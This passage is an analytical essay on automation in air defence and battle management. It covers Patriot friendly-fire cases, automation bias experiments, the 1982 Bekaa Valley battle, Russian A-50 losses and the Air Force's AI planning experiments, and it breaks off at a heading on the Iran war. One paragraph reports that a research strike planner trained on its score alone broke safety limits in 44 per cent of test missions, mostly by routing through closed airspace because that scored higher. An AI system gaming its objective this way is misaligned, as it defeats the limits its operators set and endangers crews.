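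Hawley (2007) calculates that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements by American units, or two out of eleven. (This is unrelated to the 18 per cent in the earlier base-rate example.) With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also combines nine engagements of ballistic missiles, all of which were probably successful, with two that destroyed aircraft, both of which were mistakes.

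After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that needed to be intercepted. If it had, the order might have led to more deaths than the two friendly-fire mistakes.

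### Supervision in name only

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. A supervisor makes a difference only by rejecting some of the machine's errors. To do this, the supervisor must know how the system fails and have information from outside it, enough time, and commanders who tolerate hesitation. A crew without these will approve whatever appears on the screen, producing the same result as automatic mode with a delay of a few seconds.

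The Army's own inquiry supports much of this. It criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and found Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training never covered the problem. Hawley found similar errors after the war. In 2005 and 2006, soldiers trained for a test of new Patriot software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq, but during the test they again fired on friendly aircraft too often.

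That test is suggestive, but it had no comparison group of expert crews. Hawley also had a stake in the result, since he had predicted the problem and his laboratory was advising on the solution. By 2017 he was less sure of the solution, and wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, because it demands a vigilance that people may be unable to sustain.

Poor training is not the only explanation. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four cases that include the Patriot shootdowns, traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. The Tornado shootdown fits this explanation well. The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but their training covered generic threats, not Iraq's weapons or false alarms. Tighter classification criteria might have saved the aircraft without any action by the crew.

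Giving operators more control also lets more missiles through, and the number grows with the size of the attack. Suppose, as in 2003, that a computer recommends firing at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. If the crew rejects half of the mistaken recommendations and one in ten of the correct ones (illustrative rates), it saves one aircraft and lets through 0.9 missiles on average. With 90 missiles and two friendly aircraft, it still saves one aircraft but lets through nine missiles. More may get through while the crew is deciding.

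Hawley agrees that a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly calls for near-autonomous operation, and he warns that supervisors who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed. But he disagreed with the Army about using that mode under ordinary conditions in crowded airspace.

Hawley reports that the Army increased oversight of firing decisions, accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, and began teaching crews to question its classifications. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots. But the Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts.

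### Aegis and rules set in advance

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two:

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification rules that the crew can switch on separately |
| Computer picks out threats, person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
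| Computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

Aegis commanders decide in advance what the ship may engage automatically. Under Auto-Special, the ship fires only at threats that meet set parameters, and a person can halt the engagement. Suppose a captain limits automatic fire to objects that fly faster than 500 metres a second, come within 40 kilometres, head for the ship and do not answer IFF. The ship would not automatically fire on a jet returning to its carrier at 130 metres a second, even if the jet's transponder had failed. It would also not fire on a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second, which the crew would have to deal with themselves. Lowering the minimum speed to 200 metres a second would cover the missile, but also any friendly jet that flew faster than that and met the other criteria.

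This lets a person make the judgement when there is time, knowing which enemy the ship faces and which friendly aircraft are nearby. Patriot also fired according to set criteria, but those that led to the Tornado being shot down were generic ones already in the computer. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking it over.

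The Navy also involves more people between detection and firing. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone, and their training stresses that equipment fails. A 1991 Navy manual warns that IFF may be faulty and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can still be treated as hostile.

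The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters. People aboard Aegis ships made the decisions when USS Vincennes destroyed an airliner and when USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators found the loss of the jet entirely avoidable. There is no fair way to say which service has done better, because Aegis ships and Patriot batteries face different threats, a cruiser has far more people in its combat centre than the two who sat in a Patriot control van, and the comparison gives no error rates per engagement.

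### Experiments on trust

Accidents show that crews sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often or who is most at risk. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied these questions with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

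After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

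People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it and tended to reject even good advice from it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds for missile crews, a short introductory course could make some of them worse supervisors. But the experimenters did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

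In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice 14 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the public. Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent and does not explain the discrepancy, but in both versions the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public.

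The cadets also gave more weight to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this.

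A simpler explanation for much of the gap in switching is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If the advice was right half the time, as the design implies, it contradicted both groups equally often. In those disagreements, a cadet with 77 per cent accuracy would have been right 77 per cent of the time and had good reason not to switch, whereas a member of the public lost little accuracy by switching. The raw switching rates do not adjust for this difference. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

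Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also very different from Patriot, which was right about almost every ballistic missile. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators are therefore most likely to miss errors when a system is usually right.

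Experience does not reliably protect operators from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* contrasts two studies. In one, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. In the other, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Operators who spend years with a system that is nearly always right may stop checking it.

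Hawley's training proposals partly answer this objection. He wants crews to practise on "tough cases", and the Defense Science Board, in its full report, called for confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. A simulator can mislabel a returning jet every week, so crews can practise recognising and rejecting an error that they might see only once in a career of real service.

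## Attacks on the battle management system itself

Even a well-trained crew depends on radars, data links and software, and an enemy can attack any of them. Some attacks are obvious to the defenders, but others leave the air picture looking normal.

Destroying a radar or a control aircraft leaves a gap in the air picture. Operators can usually tell that tracks have stopped updating, but not where the aircraft have gone. The area where an aircraft could be grows with the square of the time since its last report, so after four minutes it is 16 times as large as after one.

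Jamming a radar has a similar effect, which is why SAGE's operators had to go back to tracking by hand. If the enemy jams a data link instead, the radars still work, but each crew sees only what its own radar detects. Nobody can tell the crew that another battery is already firing at the same target or that friendly fighters are on their way home.

False targets add misleading tracks. A small drone that looks like a bomber on radar can draw missiles away from real attackers and tempt crews to switch on radars they had kept hidden. False information can also arrive by voice, as when North Vietnamese controllers posed as pilots to mislead Teaball.

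Software intrusion is the hardest attack to notice. If an intruder deleted a track or changed its label, the screen would still look normal, and the crew might act on the false picture without the warning a blank screen would give. Even a crew that notices something odd may not suspect an attack, since ordinary faults, like those in USS Gettysburg's links, can look much the same. There is little public evidence of such intrusions in war. Press reports claimed that Israel got into Syria's air defence network before bombing a Syrian reactor in 2007, but neither government has confirmed the intrusion.

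### Decoys and missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley

On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, Israel attacked 19 Syrian surface-to-air missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in the east of the country. It used almost every kind of attack on a command system, though apparently not software intrusion.

Israel had tried something similar in the 1973 war and failed. Tovy (2020), in *The Struggle for Air Superiority*, describes how Syrian crews on the Golan Heights fired at Israeli decoy drones, as planned, but the attacking aircraft did not arrive right behind the drones. When the attack began, the squadron had no drones left. The pilots also did not know where the batteries were, because some had moved. Israel lost 102 aircraft in that war, only five of them in air combat.

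By 1982 the Israelis knew much more. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes how drones had photographed the batteries and recorded their radar frequencies long before the invasion. The Syrians had made this easy by leaving mobile missiles in the same positions for about a year and switching on more radars than they needed for practice. Israeli crews rehearsed for over 13 months, partly against dummy batteries in the Negev desert.

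David Ivry, the commander of the Israeli Air Force, recommended waiting an extra day because he expected the Syrian defences to change. He recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that more mobile batteries moved into Lebanon that night, so an attack a day earlier would have used an outdated plan.

When the attack began at 2 p.m., the Syrian command ordered its fighters to land so that missile crews could fire at anything in the sky without identifying it. Clary describes three phases. In the first, the Israelis sent decoys that flew like attacking aircraft, with the afternoon sun behind them to make optical aiming harder. The Syrians fired most of their ready missiles at them. In the second, while the crews were reloading with their radars still on, the Israelis jammed the radars, shelled the batteries and launched missiles that homed on the radar signals. In the third, other aircraft bombed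 the surviving vans and launchers. Some Syrian crews switched off their radars to save them, which left their missiles without guidance.

The decoys made Syrian crews waste missiles and also reveal their radars at a moment when they could not fire back. The same trick had worked on Syrian crews in 1973. The main difference in 1982 was that the attackers arrived on time.

Ivry stopped the attack after about two hours, although some of his pilots still had bombs and wanted to use them. With the batteries silent, he thought the greatest remaining danger was that Israeli aircraft would shoot one another down.

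### The fighters over the valley

About twenty minutes into the attack, Syria sent its fighters back up to protect the batteries. By then Israel had destroyed the Syrian radars in Lebanon, and the radars in Syria could not detect the fighters at such low altitude. Israel also jammed the radio channels that Syrian ground controllers used. Ivry writes that Syrian formations came along the same route every three to five minutes, so the Israelis could choose where to ambush them.

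The Israelis had far better information about the air battle. Drones watched Syrian airfields, and American-built E-2C Hawkeye radar aircraft could follow the MiGs from take-off. Some F-15 crews used their own radars to take over part of the controllers' work. Israeli radios switched frequency constantly, which made them hard to jam. The MiGs' warning receivers covered only the nose and tail, so controllers tried to bring Israeli fighters in from the side.

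All this information went to a command post in Tel Aviv, where Ivry controlled the air battle himself. He explains in *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) that he sent in four fighters at a time to fight for a minute or two, and accepted that some MiGs would escape. He also had to restrain controllers who wanted to attack aircraft they had not identified.

Accounts of the Syrian losses differ, though not by much. Hurley, in *The Bekaa Valley Air Battle, June 1982*, gives the highest count for the first day:

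| Account | Missile batteries destroyed | Syrian aircraft shot down on 9 June | Total Syrian aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivry | 13 confirmed, 6 more silenced | 26 | |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 19 | About 26 | 82 |
| Clary | 17 | 23 | 85 |
| Tovy | 30 over three days | 23 | 85 |
| Hurley | 17, and 2 the next day | 29 | At least 87 by the end of July |

Other totals range from the 79 that Israel claimed at the time, according to Time's *Lebanon Invasion*, to about 90 in three days, according to another chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century*. Tovy's battery count is higher partly because it includes replacements that Syria sent in and Israel also destroyed.

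Syria first claimed to have shot down 19 Israeli aircraft on 9 June and lost 14 of its own. The Soviet army newspaper later put Israeli losses at 67 aircraft. Privately, Hurley reports, Syria's defence minister told the president that the air force had been "outclassed". A 1984 newspaper article, *How U.S. plane helped Israel win a war*, quoted a senior Syrian source as saying, "We lost over 80 pilots." Israel is therefore unlikely to have greatly exaggerated Syria's losses. Syrian fighters shot down no Israeli aircraft, although ground fire brought down a few later that summer.

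### How much the command systems decided

The battle's 85–0 score is weak evidence that the new command system made Israeli fighters more effective, although *On Target* (Stephens, 2018) calls the battle the prototype of networked air war. Israel had won almost as heavily in the air without such a network. Tovy puts its air combat record at 111 victories for four losses in 1969–70 and 277 for five in 1973. At the 1973 rate, Israel would lose an average of about 1.5 aircraft for every 85 victories, and would lose none about one time in five. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the absence of losses was "mainly luck".

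Hurley credits most of the victories to the AIM-9L, a new version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile that pilots could fire from any direction, including head-on. Syrian pilots had 1960s missiles that they had to fire from behind the target. By Hurley's count, British Harrier pilots in the Falklands a few weeks earlier scored 25 kills in 27 AIM-9L launches, without a radar aircraft like the E-2C to direct them. The controllers and the missile probably made each other more effective, though. A controller could direct a fighter in from the side, where the MiG had no warning receiver, and the pilot could fire without first getting behind it.

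Israel also had more experienced pilots, better aircraft and about three aircraft for every two Syrian ones. Hurley quotes a senior Israeli officer who thought the Syrians' tactics would have made them lose in the same way even with the best fighter in the world. But those tactics depended on ground controllers who could no longer help. One witness saw Syrian pilots flying figure-eights, apparently with no idea what to do next.

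Jamming the radios may have mattered less than destroying the radars, because a controller with a working radio but no radar picture could have told the pilots little more than to turn back.

The E-2C's part in the victory is especially uncertain. Ivry writes that Israel publicised the aircraft's success as a cover story for other activities. He says it was designed for use over the sea and had many difficulties over land, and that Israel later tried hard to sell it. Clary and Hurley both praise the E-2C, but they relied on published sources, many of them trade magazines from 1982 and 1983, which the cover story may have influenced. Ivry did use the E-2C's picture in his command post, so the aircraft was probably useful but less decisive than many accounts suggest.

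The missile batteries' failure is the strongest evidence that the attack on the command system worked. Ground defences had caused most of Israel's losses in 1973, but they shot down nothing on 9 June 1982. Better intelligence, well-timed decoys, jamming and better weapons all contributed directly to this. But Israel also chose the time and place in 1982, whereas in 1973 it had been fighting off a surprise attack on two fronts. The attack on Syria's radars and radios therefore can't be credited with all of the improvement.

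### Russia's A-50s

Russia's main airborne early warning aircraft, the A-50, also carries controllers. According to Forces News (2024), a British military news service, Russia began flying A-50s over the Sea of Azov, south-east of Ukraine's front line, only in November 2023. One crashed into the sea on 14 January 2024, and Ukraine said it had shot the aircraft down. FlightGlobal reports that within minutes an Il-22 airborne command post was also hit and had to make an emergency landing.

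Three days later Russia was flying another A-50 farther east, over its own territory. Euromaidan Press (2024), a Ukrainian news site, quotes the British Ministry of Defence as saying this probably showed that Russia was less willing to take risks. But moving a radar aircraft back by 100 kilometres reduces how far it can see beyond the front by the same distance, which cuts the warning of a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second by more than six and a half minutes.

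Despite the retreat, a second A-50 was shot down on 23 February over Russia's Krasnodar region, almost certainly by a surface-to-air missile. The British ministry saw a "remote chance" that Russian crews had hit it by mistake while trying to protect it. Another FlightGlobal report dates the two losses to 17 January and 24 February, but most accounts give the earlier dates. RBC-Ukraine (2024) put the number left at seven, which means Russia had lost more than a fifth of its A-50 fleet in the two shootdowns.

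A week later the ministry judged that Russia had very probably stopped flying A-50s in support of the war while it investigated. In an update carried by Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, the ministry said this probably left Russian aircrews significantly less aware of what was around them.

The effect on the fighting is harder to establish. The Kyiv Independent's *UK Defense Ministry* lists ten Su-34 bombers and two Su-35 fighters among Russia's reported losses in the last two weeks of February. The second A-50 shootdown may not explain these losses, because the two weeks began about a week before it. Russian pilots may also have been flying closer to the front for other reasons. Because Russia had fought for more than twenty months before sending A-50s over the Sea of Azov, losing that patrol area hurt its operations but could not have crippled them.

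### Ukraine's many small sensors

Ukraine had no aircraft like the A-50 when Russia invaded in 2022, and it spread its sensors out instead. Besides its own and donated radars, it put up thousands of microphones that detect drone engines. Civilians can report a drone or missile through a phone app, much as the Observer Corps did by telephone in 1940. Software combines many of these reports into a shared picture that mobile gun crews can see on tablets.

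A network of thousands of microphones is hard to destroy. If an enemy destroys a hundred out of ten thousand, 99 per cent still work. Microphones also transmit no radar signal, so missiles like those that homed on Syria's radars in 1982 could not target them. However, they are of little use against high-flying aircraft or ballistic missiles, and they cannot guide interceptors, for which Ukraine still needs large radars. They also depend on shared networks and software, so a power cut or an intrusion could disable many of them at once.

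Ukraine regularly publishes how many drones and missiles it has stopped, but these figures do not isolate the effect of the network, because guns, interceptors, jamming and the number of attackers have all changed during the war. Russia also sends cheap decoys among its armed drones, which makes the overall rate hard to interpret. Suppose 50 armed drones and 50 decoys cross the border, and 35 of the armed drones and 48 of the decoys are shot down, jammed or lost. The overall rate is 83 per cent, but 30 per cent of the armed drones have got through.

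A useful test would compare similar raids on areas with and without the shared picture, counting only armed drones. Without such a test, the main argument for the network is that it obviously helps a gun crew that would otherwise not know which way to look.

### When the link to headquarters fails

Under central control, one headquarters decides who attacks what, whereas delegated control lets local crews decide within rules they received beforehand. Central control uses weapons more efficiently as long as the communication links work.

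Suppose ten batteries face ten incoming missiles, and each battery has time for one shot with a 0.7 chance of a hit. If headquarters assigns each battery a different target, an average of three missiles get through. Suppose instead that the enemy jams the links, without damaging any radars or launchers, and each battery picks a target at random. Some missiles are then shot at more than once, while about 3.5 on average are not shot at, and the average number that get through rises to 4.8.

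Commanders can recover much of this loss by giving each battery its own sector in advance. If one missile enters each sector, the average number that get through falls back to three. But if all ten enter the same sector, more than nine get through on average, because one battery faces them alone and headquarters has no working links to send it help.

Israel has used both methods successfully. In 1969 it sent fighters towards Egyptian air bases to provoke air battles. Tovy reports that these pilots had advance permission to attack any enemy aircraft they sighted, without asking their controllers. The air force picked pilots with a lot of combat experience and areas without ground-based missiles. The pilots shot down dozens of MiGs and lost two aircraft.

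Over the Bekaa, Ivry kept much tighter control. More than a hundred aircraft were sometimes flying in about 1,500 square miles, so a pilot who attacked the first aircraft he saw could easily have hit an Israeli one. Sending in four fighters at a time also suited the Syrians' staggered arrival. Formations arriving every three to five minutes would have totaled eight to thirteen over the forty minutes of fighting, and each fight was usually over before the next formation appeared. If the Syrians had all come together, Ivry would have had to send in more fighters or let more MiGs through.

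Syria relied on central control and had no workable substitute for it. Permission to act independently might have helped its pilots a little, but they still would not have known where the Israelis were. The Israeli pilots of 1969 needed less information because they could assume that nearly any other aircraft they met was Egyptian. Delegation works best where crews can tell friend from enemy on their own.

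An enemy can also exploit the rule that batteries follow when they lose their link to headquarters. Jamming the link stops batteries from firing if they need headquarters' approval, and endangers friendly aircraft if batteries may fire at anything they can't identify as friendly. Commanders can reduce both risks by reserving safe routes for their own aircraft and by letting isolated crews fire only at targets that are clearly attacking.

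### Software that cannot hear a correction

Software can also take over when a link fails. A battery's computer already has its sensors, firing rules and last orders, so it can carry out the next step even when the link is jammed. But jamming also blocks orders to cease fire and warnings that a friendly aircraft has changed its route, so the software keeps acting on the last orders and route information it received.

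The danger to friendly aircraft grows the longer the link is down. Suppose that one friendly aircraft makes an unplanned flight through the battery's area every half-hour on average. The chance that at least one has done so within t minutes of losing the link is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 28 per cent after ten minutes and 86 per cent after an hour. The software must recognise each of these aircraft using only its own sensors and rules.

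A human crew that loses its link is missing the same information. But people may notice evidence that no rule covers, such as a jet with its wheels down, and someone can still reach them by telephone or on foot. They can also decide that their orders are out of date. Software can do this only if its designers foresaw the situation.

One safeguard makes the software stop firing if it has received nothing from headquarters for a set time. A ten-minute limit protects friendly aircraft better than a one-hour limit, but it also lets an enemy stop the battery from firing by jamming the link for eleven minutes.

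## AI that proposes battle plans

Patriot and Aegis respond to aircraft and missiles already in the air. Planning software is used earlier and for a wider range of decisions. It drafts a course of action, which is a plan for which forces do what, when and by which route, and a person then accepts, changes or rejects it. The US Air Force tested such tools in a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026, and American forces used other AI decision aids in the 2026 war against Iran.

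### What the software receives and produces

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner for air strikes in unusual detail. The planner's input is a list of 304 numbers. Some cover the position, fuel, role and weapons of up to ten aircraft, and the priority and hardness of up to six targets. Others cover the believed position, range and type of up to eight air defence systems, with the uncertainty of each position. The rest represent closed airspace, time limits and the losses the commander will accept.

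From this the planner makes six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| When to attack the air defences | Before the strike, at the same time, or not at all |
| Route of the strike aircraft | 12 |
| Route of the aircraft that attack the defences | 12 |
| Where to release weapons | Over the target or from a distance |
| Decoys | Sent ahead or not |
| Share of the main defences that may survive if the strike is to go on | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent |

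Multiplying the options gives 8,640 plans. About a quarter of them would result in no attack, because they require some of the defences to be destroyed but assign no aircraft to destroy them. In one simulated mission, two F-16s attacked first and four F-15Es followed. Half of the main defences survived, which the plan allowed, so the F-15Es continued. They destroyed 94 per cent of the target value, and all six aircraft returned.

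The system scores each plan against the commander's aims. The two largest parts of the score are 0.40 times the share of the target value destroyed and 0.35 times the share of crewed aircraft that survive. These weights can favour a plan that loses aircraft over one that loses none, which a commander might not expect. With four crewed aircraft, a plan that destroys all the targets and loses one aircraft scores about 0.66 on these two parts, while a plan that destroys half the target value and loses no aircraft scores 0.55. Bagci and colleagues therefore added firm limits. At least 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft must survive, the survivors must return with at least 15 per cent of their fuel, and no crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace.

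The planner learned by trial and error over 8,000 simulated missions, gradually becoming more likely to make choices that scored well. A version that learned from the score alone broke a limit in 44 per cent of its test missions. Three-quarters of these violations were flights into closed airspace. The scoring did not penalise these flights, and routes through closed airspace scored slightly higher than open ones.

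A computer can check before take-off whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, but it cannot be certain whether the aircraft will survive, because that depends partly on chance. Bagci and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to estimate the risk of each plan and block the dangerous ones. This version kept violations to 5 per cent or less in every test scenario. Another method averaged 3.9 per cent over 1,000 missions in five scenarios, but all 39 missions that broke a limit were in one scenario, where they made up almost 20 per cent of the 200 missions.

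The Air Force divides the work among several tools, which use messier material, including written guidance and spreadsheets of missile performance. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three. One recommends actions commanders could take against a target, another ranks the weapons or other means for each action, and a third adds any support the chosen weapon needs, such as a refuelling aircraft or a jammer. The battle manager, the officer or enlisted specialist who directs the forces, chooses from the ranked results.

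### The DASH experiments of 2025

The Air Force tested these three steps one at a time in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, companies and military programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software tools, with battle managers there to try them.

DASH 1, an experiment in April 2025, tested AI tools for choosing actions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and tripled the number of valid solutions, with errors on par with people's. But the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may account for some of the gain.

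DASH 2, held in July, covered matching weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the AI tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, at comparable accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem, so the ranking of the options matters much more than their number. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software often explained its ranking, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions.

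Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, put it at 16 times. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times faster in total time, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times faster per plan. Claude's figures do not include the time people need to check the plans. If a team needs eight minutes to check the software's ten plans, it finishes only about twice as fast as a team writing its own.

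The plans needed checking. Claude said that some were not completely viable, and gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* explains that the tools missed such details. Officials reported accuracy on par with people in the same experiment, which is possible despite these errors because people also make mistakes. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

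An error like this is hard to spot because everything else about the plan may be right. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command software programmes, wants to limit AI to narrow tasks at first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check its work on such tasks because they know roughly what the answer should look like. But the tools may be most useful where people don't know that. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so he would be least able to check suggestions that involve it.

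### How much better than people?

The strongest results came from DASH 3, in September 2025, when the tools generated complete courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

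Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled warship that was adrift, and put the staff under time pressure. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

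The software had no experience of these problems either, and both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage would probably carry over to war. But the best tool's developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat much of that work whenever the data changed.

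The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Choosing the top scorer afterwards exaggerates how good it is. If six tools each have a true rate of 85 per cent and judges score 30 plans from each, the best of the six will score about 93 per cent on average, through luck alone. Neither Henley nor Ohlund gives the number of plans, so the size of this effect in DASH 3 is unknown. It is very unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but comparing the best tool with the best human team would have been fairer.

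DASH 3 also did not fully test whether the tools had overcome the weather errors of DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant answers. But recommending an infrared weapon under cloud is a different kind of error, because the weapon exists and the software has left out a relevant fact.

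Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If the other 12 together took an hour, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by 23 per cent, from 79 minutes to 61. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point.

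Ohlund says the eventual aim is to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he explains that with a human on the loop, the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes the final decisions, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop".

### A valid plan is not a won engagement

Judges can call a plan valid if the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons suit the targets and the tactics make sense, but these criteria don't cover how the enemy will react. For example, a tool might always choose the route farthest from known missile batteries. Its plans may all be valid, but an enemy who notices the pattern can hide a mobile battery beside that route.

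In DASH 3, the best tool's plans were valid about twice as often as people's. Assuming that staffs carried out every plan unchecked and only valid plans could succeed, the two would win equally often overall if people's valid plans won twice as often as the tool's valid plans. There is no particular reason to expect so large a difference, but DASH 3's published scores cannot rule it out. DASH 2 included a simulated battle between two sides, in 45-minute runs, but the reported results cover speed, the number of options and errors, not aircraft lost or targets destroyed.

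The Air Force's 2026 experiments have moved somewhat closer to such a test. In May, a larger event called MASH combined the three kinds of tool, from different companies, into one process. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Combining tools also lets errors accumulate, as they do along the engagement sequence, because every step has to be right. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the early results resembled those of previous rounds but that analysis was still under way.

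Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the runs and that the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do. Game theory is the right subject for testing plans against an enemy, but the official account gives no performance figures.

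Academic researchers have gone further by testing plans in simulators. Bagci and colleagues ran theirs against defences whose positions varied from mission to mission. Some defenders kept their radars silent until the attackers were close. But the defenders did not adapt their tactics to the planner's usual behaviour.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a Chinese team at Zhengzhou University, tests plans against a more active opponent. Language models with different roles explore routes, assess the situation and combine the results into a plan, which another component checks against fixed limits. A simulated enemy then predicts where the most important units will go and moves its defences and fire accordingly. The system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational costs by 41.7 per cent compared with a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. The reacting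 enemy suppressed the attackers 31.8 per cent more than a traditional rule-based one did, so tests against an enemy that follows a fixed script can make a plan look better than it is. These results compare software only with other software, and do not show whether the system would outperform a human staff.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) also sets opposing plans against each other, in a small benchmark with synthetic data. The benchmark scores plans using its own formula and a checklist based on US Army doctrine, so a high score is weaker evidence than success in a simulated battle.

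Some officers doubt that any such score can capture enough of war. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army examines COA-GPT, an experimental planner built on a language model. He accepts that AI can speed up planning but warns against relying too heavily on numerical measures, citing the American "body count" in Vietnam, which rose without bringing victory closer. His warning is a good reason not to treat 97 per cent validity as a forecast of success, but a weaker reason to prefer human plans, because human planners face the same uncertainty and their plans in DASH 3 scored much worse.

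The Air Force now wants to use AI on both sides of its wargames. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said that the tools it uses to explore American courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). This would allow far more trials than human players could manage. But if both sides use the same software, they may share its blind spots, and a plan could win every game and still fail against an enemy who thinks differently. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently and that the Air Force does not really know how to represent the fog of war.

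### Strike planning in the Iran war

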